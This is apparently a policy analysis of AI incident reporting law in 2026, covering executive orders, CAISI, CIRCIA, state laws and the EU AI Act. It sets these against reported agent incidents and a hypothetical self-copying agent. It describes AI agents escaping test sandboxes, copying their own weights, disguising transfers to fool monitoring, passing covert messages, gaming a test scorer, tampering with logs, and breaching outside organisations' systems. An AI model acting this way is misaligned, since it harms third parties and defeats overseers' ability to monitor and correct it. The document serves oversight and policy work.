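On 2 June, four weeks after the May announcement, President Trump signed an order creating a second voluntary route to early access. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it. The order required them to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but it does not name CAISI.

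Under the order, the agencies first develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose these partners together, and sharing models with them is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

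The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can decline to take part. Nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial oversight. That is possible, since agencies would gain experience of classified testing and developers would get used to allowing time for it before release, but the order itself could not make participation a condition of release.

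CAISI's role in the new arrangement is uncertain. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought that assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, wrote that some officials had complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Both could prove true if the security agencies take over the decisions and keep using CAISI's testers.

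The access framework does not require anyone to report an incident. Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but Northgate's agent didn't need a vulnerability because it had a working password. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Northgate did not intend its agent to enter the plant, and the main federal hacking offences generally require intent, but its lawyers might still hesitate to report the break-in voluntarily, given the new priority.

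### The Mythos and Fable decision

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order that promised no mandatory licensing, the administration required a licence for two of Anthropic's models. The promise did not prevent this because it only limited what that section of the order could authorise, and Commerce acted under export-control law.

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.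 Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). He withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

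This is a good case for testing CAISI's influence, because the decision concerned a developer with a testing agreement and came from CAISI's own department. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models recently, but Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved, both here and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer cited a Politico list of seven officials who gave input when the White House first responded to Mythos, which included Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, but nobody from CAISI. Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pushed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

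The public evidence suggests that CAISI at most informed people who were deciding on other grounds. As Transformer noted, nobody in the government or at the frontier developers is legally obliged to listen to it. But CAISI may have had more influence than is publicly known. Officials worried about foreign spies would want to know how capable the models were, and CAISI could have told them in a classified briefing. Transformer also relayed a report that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was pursuing afterwards.

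The episode also shows that a testing agreement offers little protection. Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and still received the letter. No public evidence shows that a CAISI finding prompted the controls, so the episode doesn't establish that Anthropic suffered for its openness. Another developer's lawyers may still worry that openness could hurt their client, particularly when discussing an incident rather than a routine test.

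### The missing page and the halted reports

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the three new agreements from its website within a week of publishing it. On the afternoon of 11 May the old link led to an error message, and later it redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The text is still on NIST's website, and NIST also sent it out in an e-mail bulletin. Removing the page does not cancel the agreements, but it may have left companies unsure how firmly the administration supported the arrangement.

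The halt to publications was more serious. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo. At the time, concern was growing that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

It is reasonable to argue for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of what an American model can attack would interest foreign intelligence services. Budd argued for openness in his June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He wrote that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted it to work with CAISI, which would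 publish "to the extent possible". A public summary without the dangerous details would address most of the concerns on both sides.

CAISI still published some work on Chinese models, including the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July. But Khanna complained in August that it had reportedly stopped publishing findings on how far these models repeat the Communist Party's positions or censor their answers. The Action Plan had told CAISI to research this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the blocked reports and the removed documentation.

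During the pause, CAISI could presumably still tell developers about weaknesses it found in their own models. Competitors, whose models might have the same weaknesses, would no longer read about them in public reports.

### What voluntary access can and cannot buy

The voluntary approach has advantages that a compulsory one could easily lose. CAISI added three large developers in May 2026 without waiting for Congress, which would have to pass any bill for compulsory testing. Developers also gave it models with their safeguards removed, sometimes before release. A company acting under compulsion might supply only what the law required, as late as the law allowed, and have a lawyer check every answer. CAISI is a small centre that depends on technical conversations with engineers, so willing cooperation is very useful to it.

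Early access is also valuable even if CAISI cannot block a release. The developer can fix weaknesses before millions of people use the model, and agencies can prepare for its capabilities. When frontier models improve as quickly as they did in 2026, testing that began only after release would often come too late to do either.

But under a voluntary arrangement a developer can withhold a model, limit the time for testing or reject the findings. The companies that most need testing may never sign. The benefits are also hard for outsiders to check. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out, perhaps because they were classified.

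The developers' openness about their models is weak evidence that they would be equally open about incidents. A company that submits a model for testing expects the testers to find faults, which it can fix quietly before anyone is hurt, whereas reporting an incident means admitting that something has already gone wrong, perhaps on someone else's computers. Northgate could give CAISI its next model with the safeguards removed and still not mention the waterworks incident.

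## Reporting duties that already bind US developers, and what they miss

Judging by their public terms, the testing agreements do not require a developer to disclose an incident. But several federal, state and European laws require companies to report particular events within days, and an AI incident sometimes qualifies. For about a year, the federal government also had a mandatory reporting scheme aimed specifically at frontier developers.

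### The lapsed reports to the Commerce Department

President Biden's order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were training "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. These are general-purpose models capable of seriously threatening national security. Until Commerce set a threshold of its own, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The companies had to report on:

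- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and a company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using this power on AI developers. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the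 reports quarterly. A company would tell the bureau about any relevant activity planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days.

This is the closest the federal government has come to requiring reports from frontier AI developers, but it was poorly suited to incidents. The reports were to cover models, plans and test results at regular intervals. If an agent had broken out of its test environment in January, the bureau might have read about it in April, and only if one of its questions covered the event. The AI Safety Institute already existed, but the administration that had created it proposed to send the compulsory reports to the bureau instead, which had investigators and enforcement powers. NIST was to write guidance on the testing.

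The scheme ended before the rule became final, because Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. The revocation did not repeal section 705, but Congress had last set that section to expire on 30 September 2025. The reports could be revived only if Congress has extended the section since, and they would then need a new order or regulation. That would probably face a court challenge, because a company could argue that a law about industrial capacity does not authorise permanent safety reporting.

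### Cyber incident reports to CISA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require companies in 16 sectors, including dams and banking, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It will cover about 316,000 organisations, according to one estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

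No developer has to report under CIRCIA yet, because the duty begins only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the law gave it 18 months, until around October 2025, to finish, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. CISA missed that deadline, then targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review as of 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

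The proposal would cover most large AI developers, although it does not mention them as a group. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and a company in a listed sector is covered if it is too big to count as a small business. A company of any size is covered if it knowingly sells software or IT services to the federal government, as several frontier developers do. CISA could still narrow the coverage. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* noted that industry and members of Congress had objected to its breadth, although CISA is unlikely to depart from the parts fixed by statute.

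Those fixed parts matter most for AI. A cyber incident is an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. The incident also has to be substantial, which under the proposal means that it leads to at least one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
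- a disruption of its business or of its ability to deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain.

The duty to report always falls on the company that experiences the incident. CISA explained in the Federal Register notice that an outside service provider whose compromised product harms a customer must report only if the provider is itself a covered entity and suffers a substantial incident of its own. The notice places no heavier duty on a company whose software carries out the attack.

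CISA would have some power to enforce the rule. If a company failed to report an incident, CISA could request information, issue a subpoena, take the matter to court through the Attorney General, and refer the company to officials who can bar it from federal contracts. Companies would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, which would help keep logs from being lost before anyone asks for them.

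### Investors, defence contracts and car crashes

A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose any material cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, though the Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety. The definition covers unauthorised events "on or conducted through" the company's systems, but only if they endanger those systems or the information on them. If a company's AI agent broke into someone else's server and left the company's own network intact, the break-in might not count as a cybersecurity incident, even if it led to expensive lawsuits. Other securities rules might then require the company to disclose the lawsuits.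 A privately held developer does not have to file these incident disclosures.

Defence contractors must report cyber incidents that affect protected defence information, or the systems that hold it, to the Defense Department within 72 hours. The contract clause is broader than CIRCIA in one respect, because it includes "potentially adverse" effects. It binds about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A frontier developer with a military contract may be among them, but its ordinary training network probably holds no protected defence information.

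Crash reporting for automated vehicles is a better precedent. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered manufacturers and operators of these vehicles to report crashes. Under the June 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report severe crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company cannot avoid reporting by concluding that the human driver was at fault.

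The highway agency's crash order requires the company behind the automated system to report, whoever gets hurt, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out which software was steering. CIRCIA instead relies on the injured party to report. The agency could issue its order without new legislation because Congress had long ago given it power to demand reports from vehicle manufacturers, whereas CAISI has no such power over AI developers.

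### Duties owed to states and to the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for frontier developers and has a duty to match. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
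- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is the only one of the four categories that can apply before anyone is harmed. "Catastrophic risk" is itself defined as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

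New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. A developer active in Illinois would also have to check that state's SB 315. California's emergency office is allowed to pass reports to the federal government but does not have to, and no federal agency is responsible for requesting them.

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It has formally applied since August 2026, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 matters more to frontier developers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office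 without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, and several American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed its safety chapter. Companies that have not signed are still bound by Article 55 and must show in some other way that they comply.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule, not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident experienced by a covered company | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Subpoena, court action, possible loss of federal contracts |
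| Securities disclosure | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days from the finding that it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission, and the public | Enforcement action, including fines |
| Vehicle crash order (June 2025 version) | A severe crash with automation recently engaged | Five days | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Civil penalties for each day |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts life or limb in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
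| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Fines under national rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

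### A copy on a rented server

Suppose that Northgate, the imaginary developer from the waterworks case, is training a new agent on software tasks. Some of the tasks involve setting up test machines, so the agent has a working key to Northgate's cloud account. The agent uses the key to rent a server, copies its own weights there and starts a second copy of itself. Nineteen hours later, an engineer notices the charge and shuts the server down. The copy does not access any other company's systems, nobody outside Northgate obtains the weights, and Northgate pays the cloud host for the server.

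Many people who worry about advanced AI would consider this one of the year's most important events. Northgate is privately held, sells software to federal agencies and offers its models in California, New York and the EU. It has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Rule | Must Northgate report? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under Executive Order 14110, had they survived | No, since this was training rather than a red-team test | Red-team testing |
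| CIRCIA, as proposed | Doubtful | Without lawful authority; substantial |
| Securities disclosure | No, because it has no listed shares | Registrant; for a listed company, material |
| Defence contract clause | Only if the affected systems held protected defence information | Covered defense information |
| Vehicle crash order | No | Crash |
| California SB 53 | No, unless the agent deceived Northgate | Death or bodily injury; deceptive techniques |
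| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | High-risk |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within five days | Self-exfiltration |

Whether Northgate must report under CIRCIA changes as it learns more. On Sunday morning the engineer sees only that a complete set of weights has left the network, and she suspects theft. Under the proposal, a company that is unsure of the cause must report if it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority and that the incident was substantial. CISA would typically count the "meaningful exfiltration of data" as substantial, so Northgate's 72 hours to report have probably begun.

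By Sunday evening, Northgate can see from the logs that its own agent did it. A company that is certain of the cause has to report only if the act was without lawful authority. Northgate's lawyers can argue that the agent had that authority, because it was Northgate's software, running on the company's network with a key the company had given it. They could add that the weights went no further than a server Northgate was paying for, so little confidentiality was lost.

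The agent arguably still lacked authority, because its permission to set up test machines did not extend to copying itself. An employee who used the same key to take the weights home would plainly lack authority, and the Federal Register notice accepts that an employee's unauthorised access can be reportable if its effects are serious enough. This seems the better reading, but CISA wrote the proposal with human intruders in mind and the text does not settle the matter. Oddly, Northgate's duty to report is clearest while it fears an ordinary break-in and becomes doubtful once it knows that it has lost control of an agent.

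California's law doesn't cover the basic case because nobody died or was injured. It could apply if the agent had also labelled the transfer "nightly backup" so that Northgate's monitoring would ignore it. That looks like a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring, and it would have happened in ordinary training rather than in a test designed to provoke it. Northgate would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It might if the model could break into well-defended networks, but it probably wouldn't if a weaker model did exactly the same thing. The company makes this judgement first, about its own product, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

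The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have fit Northgate's case better. It listed the "escape" of a model's weights among its safety incidents, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Northgate could still have disputed the evidence, but the rule would not have required an injury or a lie. The final version replaced that list with California's.

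The EU's code of practice is the only instrument discussed here that expressly covers what the agent did. Its five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to models that exfiltrate their own weights. Northgate's lawyers could still argue that the copy was not a serious incident, because the AI Act defines one by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and the copy had no such result. They might also argue that a model still in training is not yet on the European market. But the code's wording is explicit enough that reporting is the safer course for a company that has signed it. The AI Office in Brussels would therefore probably learn of the escape within a week, but no US federal agency would have a clear right to be told.

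### Whether cyber law is enough

The United States could finish implementing CIRCIA and rely on it for AI incident reports, an option with considerable advantages. CISA already has a portal and staff who read incident reports. CIRCIA adds a deadline, subpoenas and record-keeping, and it keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court. Serious misbehavior by AI agents tends to involve breaking into computers, and CIRCIA will often cover the owners of those computers. Adding a few questions about AI to CISA's form would cost far less than building a new system.

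Cyber reporting treats a company's systems as the target of an incident, but an AI system can also be the source. If a thief steals a model's weights, or plants instructions that make an agent leak its owner's files, the AI system is the target and its operator is a victim. If an agent breaks into someone else's network, the AI system is the source, and the victim may never have heard of the agent's developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* defines security as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. If an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it against a third company, the agent is both target and source. Northgate's self-copying agent is also hard to classify, because the company is the victim of its own product.

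Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, the waterworks might have to report the lowered chlorine if it serves more than 3,300 people. But it could tell CISA only that somebody logged in at night with a valid password and changed a setting, and CISA would reasonably start looking for a criminal or a foreign government. Northgate has the logs that explain what happened, but it does not have to report because its own systems suffered no loss. A subpoena would be little help, because CIRCIA provides them for covered companies that seem to have suffered an incident and failed to report it.

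The nine other plants would not report either. Northgate's agent had read their passwords without using them, and CISA says that unused credentials that have since been deactivated typically need not be reported, nor do intrusions that a firewall stops in time. CISA acknowledged that other reporting systems include potential harm and that there are good policy reasons for doing so. But it reads CIRCIA as requiring actual effects, and it concluded that it may raise the statutory threshold but not lower it. If that reading is right, CISA cannot require near-miss reports by changing the rule, and Congress would have to amend the act.

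Better forms would mostly help with incidents that already get reported. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed questionnaire for its existing portal, covering malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to MeriTalk. It also uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' tactics, which should make it easier to connect separate reports of the same campaign. Investigating an incident that involves an AI agent would require other details too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests recording the agent's tools, its level of autonomy and what it read from and wrote to memory. The victim of an intrusion usually has none of this information, but the agent's developer or operator may have all of it, which is a strong reason to require them to report as well.

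An amended CIRCIA could do that, and could cover near-misses, without creating a separate system for AI. It would still leave out incidents that don't threaten any computer's security, such as a model talking a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, or the false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police.

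## How the government learned of the 2026 agent incidents

No federal law clearly required developers to report the agent incidents of 2026, so the government learned of them through whatever channels the companies and their victims chose to disclose them. In each incident, an agent that its developer was training or testing acted on computers or websites outside the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

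Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems while trying to solve a test of their hacking ability, and downloaded some private code and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards.

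The trouble began in May, when agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at around that time. OpenAI then had two more chances to understand the problem before the attack:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
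- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. OpenAI took the server offline, told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

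Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July, according to its timeline, which Dubach relayed on his personal website. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it.

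OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, another alarm prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because it knew an attacker had taken them, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

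It is unclear which law-enforcement agency received Hugging Face's report, what the agency did with it, or when CISA and CAISI learned of OpenAI's role. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, independent researchers and the affected companies, but no government body, though OpenAI may have contacted one.

CAISI's testing agreement with OpenAI might not have helped much either. At least in its 2024 form, it covered models intended for public release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the incidents.

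OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

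The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used the message system that week. Agents also worked together for days to trick the program that scored their test, and some tried to tamper with logs. A federal investigator with legal powers could have chosen the period and examined the missed warnings of May and June just as closely. She would also have needed some assurance that the logs were intact.

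### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest dated to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

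Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. One unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic told the three organisations and its partner on 27 July, and the public on 30 July. Accounts differ on how many of the victims already knew. Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reported that none of them had detected the intrusion, while State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reported that two had not. On either account, at least two organisations first learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. A law that relies on victims to report, as CIRCIA does, would have produced no reports from those two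 until Anthropic told them.

It is not established whether Anthropic or any of the victims told a federal agency before 30 July, or what any agency did afterwards.

### Visa applications and other government websites

Anthropic then widened its search from cybersecurity tests, in which it had meant to disable internet access, to any run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed it, according to a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). It found no other incidents as serious as those it had reported over the summer, but it did find one involving an unreleased model that had been asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted the form there.

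The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the State Department processed none of them and that an official said the model had not compromised its systems. The year is slightly uncertain because HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* placed both months in 2026, while PJ Media dated the 19 applications to August 2025. If PJ Media is right, the department learned of them more than a year late.

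Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a newly created White House task force on AI, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It wrote that some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many federal agencies were involved.

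The same review turned up the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to PJ Media, the tip was sent on 18 July and discovered on 28 September, and Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. A spam filter had stopped the tip before any detective saw it, so the police had little chance of noticing the problem themselves. Hoefer noted that the police still criticised the delay.

The Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. It called this "not optional" but did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa case had prompted the task force's first "action". The Force did not exist in July, so it has no response to the Hugging Face attack to compare with this one, and it is unclear whether Washington reacted because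 one of its own websites was involved.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and other government agencies, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cited Bloomberg. The Associated Press reported that the incidents happened in the summer. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered them, whether it told the agencies before the public, or what the agencies did. Separately, the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents thought to be linked to OpenAI.

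### The delays compared

The numbers in brackets are days since the event. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July, when the agents entered its live systems. A range means that only the month of the event is known, and "late September" means the 21st to the 30th.

| Incident | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | Federal agency knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, from 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | Not established; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July (5); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10) |
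| Earliest Anthropic breach, April | By 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | Not established | 30 July (91–120) |
| One visa application, May | Late September (113–152) | 8 October (130–160) | 8 October (130–160) | 9 October (131–161) |
| 19 visa applications, August, if in 2026 | Late September (21–60) | 8 October (38–68) | 8 October (38–68) | 9 October (39–69) |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | By 9 October (83) | 9 October (83) |
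| OpenAI agents on federal websites, summer | Not established | Not established | Not established | September |

Where the dates are known, the developers took longer to discover what their agents had done than to tell the victims once they knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the incident. Anthropic took three days to give notice in July. In the autumn, it took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police and between eight and 17 days to notify the State Department.

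The developers decided whom to tell, and they mostly told the victims. Telling victims first is sensible, since they can change their passwords or delete false records. But it means that a federal agency can count on hearing from a developer only when the agency's own systems are involved. Anthropic told the State Department directly about the visa applications. CISA might have used news of the July break-ins to warn other companies, but it had no comparable basis for expecting a developer to notify it.

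No public evidence shows that either developer told CAISI about any of these incidents. Neither OpenAI's account of its initial response nor the Force's statement of 9 October mentions CAISI. Anthropic says that in October it told the White House and the agencies involved, which would include CAISI only if the model had misused one of NIST's websites. Either company could have told CAISI privately. But if their testing agreements had made CAISI a natural place to report incidents, someone would probably have mentioned such a report by now.

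The press does not seem to have been the first to report any of the three main cases. Hugging Face disclosed its own case five days before OpenAI did. Anthropic revealed its July breaches after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look for them. In October, Anthropic contacted the State Department before publishing, and the Philadelphia police announced the false tip.

### Whether disclosure worked without a mandate

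Defenders of the voluntary approach can make a good case from these events. Two companies admitted embarrassing failures soon after finding them. OpenAI published a long technical account and let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour, which is more than a short legal notice would have required. Its disclosure also prompted Anthropic's review within two days, without a government order. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought the two disclosures gave the industry a helpful comparison.

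A reporting deadline would not have shortened the delays in the table much either. If the deadline had been 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI would have easily met it in July, and Anthropic would have met it or come close. Anthropic would have missed it in October, but those cases did little harm, and the extra week or two probably made little difference.

The table dates each developer's knowledge from when it understood what had happened, but OpenAI knew something was wrong well before then. On 5 July, responders found that agents had seized control of an internal server. If the law had required developers to report near-misses during testing within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to report this by 8 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July.

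An early report might not have prevented the attack. An official would have had to read it, see that agents capable of taking over one server might break into others, and persuade OpenAI to halt its tests, all within three days. A small agency with no power to stop the tests could easily have failed. OpenAI's own responders had more information, and the tests still resumed on 7 July.

An official receiving incident reports would have had a better chance of helping after 16 July. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose it was. OpenAI knew that its agents had recently seized a server, but did not connect this with Hugging Face. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realise that each had information the other lacked. An official with a report from each could have asked OpenAI to check its agents' internet traffic, and might have found the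 link up to four days sooner. The delay mattered because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July.

The voluntary system also depended on OpenAI's decision to go public. Had OpenAI settled the matter quietly with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have reviewed its transcripts that month. In that case, Anthropic would have warned the organisation breached in April even later, or perhaps never. Voluntary disclosure worked in July, but through a fortunate sequence of events.

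A company's blog post is also a poor substitute for a report to the government. Anthropic had good reasons to leave out the names of the affected organisations, but an agency trying to protect others might need those names, along with technical details that a company shouldn't publish.

### The incidents nobody can count

Any argument from successful disclosures has a selection problem, because it leaves out incidents that were never disclosed. Six known incidents could be all that occurred, if companies found and disclosed every one, or they could be a tenth of 60, if companies found half and disclosed a fifth of those. The public cannot tell which is true. It also cannot calculate a typical delay, because an incident that a company never discovers has no end date.

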